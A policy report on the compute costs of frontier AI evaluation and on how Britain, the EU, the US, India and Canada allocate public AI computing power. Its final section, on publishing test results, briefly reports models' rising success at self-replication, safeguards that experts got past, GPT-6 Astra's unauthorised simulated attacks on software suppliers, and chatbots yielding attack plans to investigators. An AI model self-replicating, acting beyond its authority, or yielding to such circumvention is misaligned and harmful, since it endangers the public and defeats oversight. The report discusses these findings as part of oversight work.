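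On HealthBench, which asks medical questions, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the cap to 10 million added just 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues counted answers above the median score as successes, splitting the same budget across ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one success from 50% to 78%. One long attempt is therefore a poor use of tokens on these questions, though several short ones may be worthwhile.

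*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Larger compute budgets raised scores on Cybench, a set of attack tasks, but made no meaningful difference on a defensive test in which the model investigates a past intrusion. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or trying an attack. If so, a regulator can test medical advice with little compute but cannot rely on such a small test for cyberattacks.

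### The price of a set of tests

At its 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. Ten attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost about $8,000 at the average price, or $48,000 if every attempt cost $60.

Longer tasks can cost much more. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. One attempt at one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this benchmark.

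| Type of attempt | Price of one | Price of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber task, average | $10 | $8,000 |
| AISI cyber task, upper limit | $60 | $48,000 |
| MirrorCode, the 14-hour run | $251 | about $200,000 |
| MirrorCode, the 19-day run | $2,600 | about $2.1 million |

At AISI's prices, billion-token tasks would cost a similar amount. A billion tokens is 20 times AISI's limit, so if costs rose in proportion, the average attempt would cost $200 and the full set $160,000, or $960,000 at the upper price. Few evaluators would make ten attempts at every task of that size. Epoch AI's regular MirrorCode ranking uses three attempts at each of 30 tasks, or 90 per model, and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt.

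Evaluators also need enough time for long attempts. They can run many at once, but more accelerators will do little to shorten an attempt in which each step depends on the one before. A 19-day attempt would not have fitted into the few days AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and even the EU code's 20 business days would leave time for only one, with no chance to follow up the result.

Evaluations also cost more when successes are rare. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a dangerous task, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of showing at least one success. An evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Running that many attempts on each of 80 tasks would cost about $240,000 at AISI's average price, and more than $1.4 million at $60 an attempt.

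Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives comparable figures from outside government. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 published research papers, costs about $9,500 to run once on one agent, including $1,320 for another model to grade the results.

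Hugging Face concludes that the cost of evaluation has become a barrier to accountability, because universities, journalists and even AI safety institutes may be limited by money before they are limited by technical skill. This is convincing for a university group or a newspaper, but less so for a national institute, which could pay for the 800 attempts at AISI's average price with a small part of one engineer's salary. Testing every important model thoroughly would cost more. A speaker in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that it might cost millions of dollars a year.

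Spending more does not guarantee a better test. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of tasks right, while another with a different model and scaffold got 42% right and cost $171 to test. An expensive evaluation can still underestimate a model if the scaffold is poor.

Some evaluators avoid computing costs by accepting help from the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have given it access and tokens. A modest public budget for tokens could end the need for donated tokens, but evaluators would still depend on the companies' servers.

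### Falling prices and early stopping

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used index of AI performance is falling by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging gave anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. A test run on a model last year should therefore soon be cheap to repeat on that model.

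Evaluators of new models get less of this saving, because they have to set harder tasks and let the models work longer. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that on the same MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. A government cannot safely assume that its evaluation bill will shrink each year.

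Evaluators can also save money by stopping once they have learned enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool that AISI built for this. As results come in, optstop calculates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. With the usual settings, it stops when there is a 97% probability that the rate lies within a range five percentage points wide. It also stops if further attempts are barely narrowing the range.

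Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 questions repeated ten times. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts, and shortening the tests changed the score by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. These were question-and-answer and writing tests, not long agent tasks. AISI expects smaller savings where an evaluator has planned fewer attempts, as is usual when each one is expensive.

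Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of its range by five, so testing can't stop until the actual range narrows to one percentage point. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, but Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, which predicts partway through an attempt whether the agent will succeed and then stops the attempt. This changes scores by about one to two percentage points. The method has to learn from completed attempts at the same tasks, so it suits a developer who tests each new version of an agent on the same benchmark. It looks riskier for a government testing a new kind of model, because an attempt that would have succeeded at 40 million tokens may look hopeless at 10 million.

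### Hosting an open-weight model

These prices are all for models that someone else runs. An evaluator that wants to run an open-weight model privately needs enough accelerator memory to hold it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 accelerators with 96 gigabytes of memory each.

In practice it needs more, because the accelerators must also store intermediate results from the text the model has processed so far. These results grow with the length of the text and the number of attempts running at once, so long agent tasks need a lot of memory. Sixteen accelerators would leave about 500 gigabytes for these results.

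Kimi K3 is larger, with 1,400 gigabytes of weights that need at least 15 such accelerators, or four nodes of Isambard-AI. Two nodes are enough only if some of the weights are stored in the ordinary processors' slower memory. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, which is just over 1% of Isambard-AI. This recommendation is for running a fast service. The model can run on fewer, but long tests would take longer.

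Renting 64 H100 chips would also be affordable, at about $27,000 a week if each chip costs $2.50 an hour, as Hugging Face assumes. Evaluators do not have to write all the software for running large tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Hawk, its free platform for running large-scale evaluations in the cloud, which at least one government unit uses.

A few evaluations need accelerators even if the tested model runs on its developer's servers, because the task is to train other models. METR's RE-Bench, which measures how well an agent does AI research, has seven such tasks. In each, the agent gets up to eight hours on one to six H100s, so one full-length attempt at all seven takes 56 to 336 accelerator-hours. At Hugging Face's price, that costs $140 to $840, not counting the agent's tokens.

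### Fine-tuning, interpretability and frontier training

Fine-tuning a model needs more memory than running it. A common method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, because it keeps a precise copy of the weight and a record of recent changes to it. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model this way would take 16,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 167 accelerators with 96 gigabytes each, or about 3% of Isambard-AI. An evaluator can instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes only somewhat more memory than running the model.

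Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, often takes little more computing power than running the model, but it can produce a lot of data. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. If each layer produced 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full record would need about 1.5 megabytes per token. A million tokens would fill about 1.5 terabytes, slightly more than the model's weights. Researchers therefore usually record only selected layers or short passages.

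Researchers who develop new testing methods may also need to train models from scratch, as AISI and Geodesic Research did on Isambard-AI. They then have to evaluate every version they save. The Pythia project released 154 saved versions of each of 16 small models, 2,464 in all. Hugging Face notes that testing that many versions can cost more than training the models.

Training a frontier model still costs far more than testing it. Hugging Face estimates that training one costs $50 million to $100 million. The $48,000 set of tests is at most 0.1% of that, and the $2.1 million set is 2–4%.

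Counting arithmetic operations instead of dollars gives a similar result. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, and a model performs roughly two operations per active weight. If each of the 800 attempts used 50 million tokens, together they would need about 8 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the extra work of handling long texts. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, a size that Ruiloba Portilla includes in his comparisons, is about 1,200 times larger, or about 60 times larger if each attempt used a billion tokens. A state can therefore test frontier models seriously with a small fraction of the compute needed to build one.

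### Supercomputer, budget or neither

Some oversight needs almost no compute. A regulator can demand a developer's test records, check whether the token limits were high enough, investigate incidents and question staff. Outside researchers can also learn a lot from tests that someone else has already run. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, drew their cybersecurity curves from data AISI had collected earlier. New tests can also need very little compute when short answers are enough, as with many medical questions.

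Evaluators who test a closed-weight model on long tasks have to pay for tokens. Thousands of dollars will pay for a useful set of cyber tests. Repeated tests or a few dozen very long tasks will cost hundreds of thousands, and a continuing programme across many models may cost millions a year. Buying accelerators would not reduce this bill, because the model runs on its developer's machines.

Private tests of open-weight models, studies of a large model's internal activity, and most fine-tuning need a cluster of about a dozen to a few hundred accelerators. A public supercomputer can easily provide that, but so can a commercial cloud. The evaluator needs the cluster for days or weeks at a time, so a guaranteed share of a larger machine would work as well as a dedicated one.

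Researchers need a supercomputer to train sizeable models from scratch, retrain very large ones many times under different conditions, or run hundreds of copies of an open-weight model at once. This work mostly improves oversight methods and is rarely part of checking a particular product before release.

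## How governments build, buy and share out AI computing power

A government can own an AI supercomputer, buy time on a machine that a private company runs, or pay part of the bill when researchers and firms rent computing power themselves. Many governments now do more than one of these. For an independent evaluator, the choice affects who decides which projects run, what subjects they may cover and how much access costs.

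Governments usually allocate computing power in accelerator-hours, which most of them call GPU hours. One accelerator-hour is one chip used for one hour. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 accelerators, which could supply at most 47.7 million hours a year running continuously. A grant of 500,000 hours is about 1% of that, equivalent to using the whole machine for just under four days.

### Britain's state-owned machines

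Britain's public AI machines form the AI Research Resource, or AIRR. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the two original machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel accelerators. The government expects to have spent about £350 million on them by 2030. Isambard-AI is a £225 million facility, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Its site is 5 megawatts, according to Computer Weekly.

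The service opened in July 2025, and both machines still had the same number of chips the following April, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Narayan (2026). Capacity at Cambridge has since grown. Ministers had promised £36 million for new AMD accelerators there (UK government, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026), and applicants can now ask for time on a Cambridge machine called Zenith, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from the national research funder, UKRI.

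DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the science department's invitation to possible host sites, describes a much larger £750 million system that would start work in early 2028 with up to 10 megawatts and grow to 20–30 megawatts by 2029/30. Of that, £400 million is for specialised chips, mostly for running models rather than training them. The host will run the site, but the department will control the rules on who may use the machine.

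The British government aims to expand the AIRR to 20 times its 2025 capacity by 2030. Twenty Isambard-AIs would have about 109,000 accelerators, roughly a sixteenth of the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Britain is therefore not trying to match a frontier company, and the allocation rules matter more because there is so little computing power to share.

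#### An applicant's route

The largest recent competition was the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed on 17 July 2026. It offered up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the machine's annual capacity. Universities, companies and public bodies could each apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, to use over 6 or 12 months. The awards did not include money. The total would cover five projects at the maximum size or 160 at the minimum.

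An applicant sends a proposal through an online portal, and UKRI checks that it is eligible. Applicants then score up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline has their own proposal rejected. UKRI divides applicants into pools so that nobody can improve their ranking by marking a competitor down.

Proposals are sorted into three tiers by score. The top tier gets hours first, with a partial lottery if there are too many good proposals. Another partial lottery allocates the remaining hours within the middle tier. UKRI and BIST, the business and science department that replaced DSIT, make the final decision and can later pause a winner's access if an urgent national project needs the machine.

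Reviewers judge whether a proposal fits the priority areas, how ambitious it is, whether the applicant has used accelerators before and needs more of them, and how the applicant will handle ethical questions. The priority areas are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. A researcher who wanted to test commercial models for dangerous abilities would have had to present the work as scientific discovery, a category that includes new algorithms and software tools. A new testing method might fit that category, but a routine check of a released product would be harder to fit.

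The rules on costs would also make it harder for a charity or company that tests models. Only research organisations can apply to do fundamental research. Other non-academic applicants, unlike universities, have to pay part of the project's cost to comply with subsidy law. For industrial research by a small organisation, the free computing time can cover at most 70% of eligible costs, so if the time is worth £700,000, the organisation has to find at least £300,000. For experimental development, the limit is 45%, and it would have to find about £860,000.

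Smaller grants are easier to get. Rapid Access gives small firms up to 20,000 hours to develop products. The Gateway route gives researchers and other first-time users up to 10,000 hours over three months. It covers testing and benchmarking code and has no closing date. Its 10,000 hours would keep 64 accelerators, the number Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3, running for six and a half days. An academic evaluator could do useful work on an open-weight model in that time.

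Once UKRI approves a project, the portal sets up accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. The university aims to cut the wait between having an idea and using the machine from months to days. The large competitions are too slow for an evaluator testing a newly released model. Applicants to the July call could not start before 24 August.

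The Innovator route was for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 hours, between Gateway and the largest grants. UKRI set aside 2 million hours for it and expected applicants to have already used one of the smaller routes. The route closed in January 2026, and the open access call took over its subject area.

### Start-ups, Cosine and the AI Security Institute

British start-ups can also apply to the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million government fund that works like a venture capital firm. The unit assesses them on strategic relevance to the UK, technical quality, growth plans and how much they need the computing power. Its priority areas include "trust & assurance", so a company that makes testing tools could qualify, but it would compete with firms working on new models, medicine and defence.

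The unit made its first large grants in April 2026. Six start-ups each received up to 1 million hours on the AIRR, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. In return, several gave the fund the right of first refusal on future investments. One of the six, Doubleword, makes software that lets regulated companies and government bodies run and audit models on their own systems. The others include two biology companies and Odyssey, which builds models that simulate the world.

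Cosine received 500,000 hours on Isambard-AI, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026). The company sells an AI coding assistant to defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure, many of which cannot legally send their code to a foreign-managed server. Its software runs on the customer's own machines without an internet connection. By June 2026, Cosine had signed up large British banks, telecoms companies and defence firms to a model trained on Isambard-AI, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a "sovereign" AI*.

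Cosine's grant mainly addresses dependence on American models by giving sensitive industries an alternative. It may also improve accountability slightly, since a customer that holds the model can test it without anyone's permission. But the grant doesn't let people outside those companies test the model, and the public may find a model that runs only inside defence firms harder to examine than a commercial chatbot.

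Start-ups want far more computing time than the state has. In three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours of computing time, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 1.4 years of Isambard-AI's entire output. In response, the fund doubled the amount available.

Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the original offer at around £20 million a year. At $2.50 an hour, the rental price Hugging Face assumes, that would buy roughly 10 million hours, or a fifth of Isambard-AI's yearly computing time. Doubling the offer would raise the share to about two-fifths. The true share is probably smaller, because Tech.eu describes Cosine's 500,000 hours as worth "millions of pounds", which implies a higher price per hour.

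In its July 2025 roadmap, the UK government under Keir Starmer, which left office in 2026, guaranteed separate tracks for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. Each decides how to use its share of the computing power. AISI's share is for evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of frontier AI. AISI does not have to compete with other applicants or explain sensitive experiments to a panel of rivals.

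The guarantee doesn't specify a number of hours. AISI advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in the AIRR and the national supercomputer programme, but that figure is the value of the programmes, and AISI will use only part of them. Without a set number of hours, the guarantee is also hard to enforce. If start-ups take a larger share each year, nobody outside government can tell whether AISI's share has shrunk.

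Safety was among the official purposes of Isambard-AI from the start. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, part of the grant agreement that began in October 2023, says the money will support research that informs "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". It lists the AI Frontier Taskforce, from which AISI grew, among the public bodies the machine is meant to serve. The terms also mention universities and non-profit research organisations but not start-ups, so the grants to Cosine and the others reflect a change of emphasis since 2023.

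AISI also supports outside researchers with commercial computing power. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, offers grants of up to £1 million and £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Amazon is a partner in the project. AISI says the computing support consists of cloud and API credits, which suit researchers who need to query closed models. The £5 million is the clearest public figure for AI safety computing in Britain, and it covers time on a large commercial cloud provider's machines.

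### EuroHPC and Switzerland's Alps

EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states fund supercomputers, has deployed 12 machines. The most powerful is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia superchips, the same type Isambard-AI uses, and could supply about 210 million accelerator-hours a year. Its budget for purchase and operation is around €500 million, half from EuroHPC and half from German governments. It drew nearly 16 megawatts during a standard speed test in late 2025.

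EuroHPC and the country that hosts a machine each control a share of its computing time, roughly in proportion to what they paid. Researchers in any member state can apply for the European share, and those in the host country can also apply for the national share. An evaluator in the host country who is refused one share can therefore still apply for the other, while a British applicant has no second option when a single team makes the decision.

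Companies usually get access through an AI factory, a supercomputing site with staff who help users train and run models. EuroHPC is setting up 19 of these and 13 smaller "antennas" that give other regions access, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Under rules introduced in 2025, a small firm could ask for a trial, a quick grant of up to 50,000 computing hours or a larger grant after a fuller review. Eligible start-ups and small firms pay nothing. EuroHPC's stated aims for the factories concern innovation, and it has not announced any hours reserved for safety evaluators or the EU's AI Office.

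Switzerland's main public machine is Alps, at the national supercomputing centre in Lugano. It has 10,752 superchips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI, and drew about 7 megawatts in the same speed test. Swiss academics use it free of charge and apply with proposals, which reviewers judge on scientific merit and technical fit. A national programme led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL had more than 20 million superchip-hours a year on Alps in 2025, over a fifth of the machine's maximum, to build and study large AI models.

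The best-known result is Apertus, a language model released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 superchips at once. Training the larger version took about 6 million accelerator-hours, 12 times Cosine's grant. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, puts that training at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the largest commercial training runs.

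The Apertus team published the weights, training code, intermediate versions and the method for rebuilding the training data. Outside researchers can therefore check how the developers made the model, which open weights alone do not allow. But Apertus was never at the frontier, and its openness does not help anyone examine the closed models that most people use. It helps accountability mainly by letting evaluators try out methods on a large model whose history they know.

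### Buying time from private operators

The EU plans for public bodies to buy time on its next and largest group of machines rather than own them. Private consortia will build and run these machines in up to seven "AI gigafactories". Public spending could reach €10 billion, and EuroHPC JU expects companies to invest more than €20 billion. Governments act as anchor customers, promising to buy a large amount of computing time in advance so that investors will risk the rest of the money.

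Consortia apply to build a gigafactory, and other applicants can later apply to use it. A consortium can include companies, investors and public bodies. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factories now have. If JUPITER is the benchmark, that means between 72,000 and 96,000 processors. The consortium must also show that it has enough electricity and uses water and energy efficiently.

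EuroHPC JU published the call on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, later extended to 3 December for Lot 2 and 4 February 2027 for Lot 1. Lot 1 is open longer because some member states need more time to complete their budget procedures and commit the money. The plan was to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so evaluators are unlikely to use them before the second half of 2028.

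According to guidance EuroHPC JU wrote for governments before the call, its governing board selects the winners with help from independent experts and a financial institution. Member states have no say in the evaluation of bids, even when they are paying, presumably so that the support does not count as unlawful state aid. A state must at least match the EU's contribution to a site on its territory, and its share is capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If both paid 17%, public money would cover about a third of the equipment cost and none of the cost of the building.

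A consortium can take the public money at the start or in payments over about five years. The two options are worth the same after accounting for the cost of borrowing. Either way, the EU and the host state receive a percentage of the site's computing capacity for five years. If that percentage were also about a third, a site with 72,000 processors would give them the use of 24,000, roughly the equivalent of another JUPITER supercomputer.

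After those five years the public side loses its right to the capacity, while a state that owns its machine can keep using it. The difference may be small in practice because accelerators age quickly. The grant for Isambard-AI also pays for five years of operation, with an option for a sixth.

Each member state will decide how to use its own share, so Germany could reserve hours for a regulator while a neighbour gives everything to start-ups. The Commission could presumably use part of the EU's share for evaluations by the AI Office, since public authorities are among the intended users. EuroHPC JU, however, places a "particular focus on start-ups, scale-ups and SMEs".

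Private operation can also affect evaluators' independence. A consortium might include an AI developer or depend on one as its largest customer. An evaluator using the public share to test that developer's model would then be working on machines in which the developer had an interest, much as it would on a hyperscaler's cloud. The contract could forbid the operator from monitoring such work, or the evaluator could use a different site.

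Britain is supplementing its own machines with rented capacity. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (February 2026) set out a plan to pay one company up to £250 million, including VAT, to act as a broker. The broker would hire various cloud providers, connect them to the AIRR's application portal and support users. According to an older notice on Find a Tender, DSIT had planned to hire a single cloud provider, with some capacity reserved and more available on request. A broker makes it easier to change providers, but adds another company between the state and the machines.

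DSIT hoped the contract would run from June 2026 to March 2029. In late July it still described the cloud service as a future addition to the AIRR. Applicants would use the same portal as for Isambard-AI, and the state would still choose the projects. Evaluators would benefit most from a choice of providers, because they could avoid any with a stake in the company they were testing.

### Credits and subsidised rates

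The UK government tried out cloud credits before the broker was in place. Its *Cloud access call* offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each, about £8 million in total. Companies had one week in July 2026 to apply and could name a preferred cloud provider. Officials scored them on national benefit, likely impact, readiness and the difference the support would make. If too many applied, officials would draw the winners by lot from those that scored well enough on national benefit and readiness.

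A public supercomputing centre then hands out the credits and lends software engineers to projects that need them. Only registered companies could apply, so the pilot excluded universities and regulators. A small testing company could have applied, and the credits would have been useful if it could spend them on models that run in the provider's cloud. But it would have had to persuade officials that testing someone else's model was a "meaningful AI R&D breakthrough".

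In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has mostly matched researchers with donated resources. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Agencies offered time on government supercomputers, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI contributed cloud time, model access or software. US researchers submit a short proposal naming the resource that would suit their project and, after review, receive an allocation. Universities, non-profit organisations and federal, state and local agencies can all apply, so regulators are eligible.

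The pilot gave safety unusual prominence, and its first call for proposals focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how to test and verify models. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. These credits help researchers who could not otherwise afford to study a closed model, but they come from the company being studied. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, which would make the scheme less dependent on short-term arrangements, though donated resources could still make up a large part of the scheme.

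India subsidises the price of privately supplied computing power. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private data centre companies bid to supply accelerators at fixed rates, and the state pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the mission had secured about 38,000 accelerators, and users paid an average of around ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. Start-ups, researchers, students and government bodies apply through a common portal, and officials look more closely at large requests.

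The government gives more generous help to companies building Indian language models. It awarded the start-up Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, about 18 million accelerator-hours, or 36 times Cosine's grant. The mission's original budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion) allotted 44% to computing power and 0.2%, or ₹20.46 crore, to a programme called Safe and Trusted AI. That programme pays for research and tools, and its teams can also apply for subsidised accelerators, so 0.2% understates what safety work could receive. Even so, the programme's budget is small compared with what the state spends on building models.

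Canada combines all three approaches. Its C$2 billion strategy, announced in 2024, set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to encourage private data centres and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The help for smaller companies treats foreign suppliers differently from the British and Indian schemes. A company can use a foreign cloud, but the government pays a larger share of the bill if the provider is Canadian.

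### What the allocations show about purpose

Britain has published enough figures to compare some uses of its main machine, Isambard-AI. The percentages in this table are shares of the 47.7 million hours the machine could supply in a year. They cannot be added up into a full breakdown because some grants overlap or run for longer than others.

| Recipient | Accelerator-hours | Share of one year |
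|---|---|---|
| Open access call, mainly science | up to 8 million | 17% |
| Innovator route | 2 million | 4% |
| Each start-up backed by Sovereign AI | up to 1 million | 2% |
| Cosine | 500,000 | 1% |
| UK-LLM, models for Welsh and other UK languages | more than 500,000 | 1% |
| AISI | guaranteed, amount not stated | unknown |

The University of Bristol, the source of the UK-LLM figure, reports that the team used the computing time to study how much language models generalise from their training data and how much they memorise. Such work can help evaluators even though nobody labelled it as safety research, so counting hours by official category would understate the benefit to oversight.

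The stated amounts go to science and business, which are also the main users of comparable American, Indian and European programmes. This does not prove that governments have neglected safety evaluation, because most evaluations need few accelerators and tests of closed models usually need none. Running Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators for four weeks would take about 43,000 accelerator-hours, less than 0.1% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Cosine's 500,000 hours would be enough to run the same 64 accelerators for almost 11 months.

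For ordinary testing, evaluators benefit more from quick and certain access than from a large allocation. AISI's separate track provides such access in principle. Independent evaluators at universities can use Gateway for small projects, but for larger ones they have to compete under criteria written for scientific discovery or national economic benefit.

The terms attached to grants also show what a government wants from them. The British state asked some start-ups for an option to invest, and Sovereign AI does due diligence and expects companies to obey the law, including copyright law. The government's announcement of the first six awards did not mention a duty to let AISI test the resulting models. The government could have asked for one, since a company that wants a million free hours has a reason to agree. Such a condition would place little burden on the state, but it would apply only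 to companies that take public computing time, which none of the largest developers needs.

In February 2025 the government awarded a contract worth about £265,000 to evaluate the AIRR, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The evaluators were to find out whether the programme had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and "safer AI". Scientific papers and trained staff are fairly easy to count, but to judge whether the programme had made AI safer, the evaluators would need to know which tests or safety methods depended on its machines, and whether any developer changed a model as a result.

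## Whether state-funded computing puts AI under public scrutiny

A government can learn a lot about an AI model without telling its citizens any of it. In state scrutiny, officials examine a model and can press its developer to change it. Public scrutiny requires that people who work for neither the government nor the developer can see enough of the results to judge the model and the officials' response. State-owned accelerators may help officials run the tests, but whether anyone else learns the results depends on what the government publishes.

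### From AISI's tests to the citizen

AISI's own researchers can see everything from a test, including the transcripts, which record each step a model took. AISI tells developers about weaknesses in their models so that they can fix them. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI also uses its findings in its daily work with national security partners and with counterparts abroad. Everyone else can see only what AISI publishes.

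Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. AISI and its ministers therefore have wide discretion over what to publish and when, presumably within limits they have agreed with developers. Citizens can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but officials can refuse if release would harm national security or a company's commercial interests, and many test results involve both.

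The broadest public account so far is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which combines two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to the report, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. Success in AISI's tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other machines, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as another's, although the two models were released six months apart.

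AISI says it wants the report to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Broad trends don't help a hospital that is choosing between two products and wants to know which has weaker safeguards, or a journalist who might ask that product's developer why they are weaker.

AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is easier to defend. Publishing a detailed test of whether models help with biological weapons might teach an attacker something, and developers could train later models on the questions, which would spoil the test. But AISI can name a model and give its score without revealing the questions.

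AISI now publishes evaluation results more often than it used to. When Raconteur published *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI had tested 22 anonymised models and published only two detailed evaluations. In 2026 it published cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

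The GPT-6 Astra report is good evidence that AISI will publish findings a partner would dislike, because AISI depends on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation. Outsiders still can't tell how many such findings it keeps back. A public list of every model tested, with dates, would help even if some results stayed secret. Medical researchers similarly register clinical trials in advance so that others can notice when results never appear.

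Software security offers another model, and AISI has studied how far it suits AI safeguards. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the developer privately, then publishes once the flaw is fixed or a set deadline passes. This gives the developer time to protect its users but prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

Publishing a result does not oblige anyone to act on it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that when public and company assessments of safety differ, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers. A bad result can still embarrass a company, worry its customers or prompt questions in Parliament, but only if people outside government hear about it.

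### Washington and Brussels

The American testing body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a news report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The original story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Six weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, so the halt was either incomplete or allowed exceptions. The assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models. That finding may be sound, but if CAISI reports only on foreign models, Americans will learn little from its reports about the products they use most.

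The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under freedom of information law to see it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in mid-September that officials had handed over 132 pages, which Marcus thought revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. Without these documents, the public cannot fully check what the government asks of a model or whether it applies the same standard to every company.

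The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has been much more open. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The GAO named all four products. It does not answer to the president, which presumably made publication easier. Its investigators were testing the products with safeguards on, so they probably needed little more than ordinary accounts and some skill.

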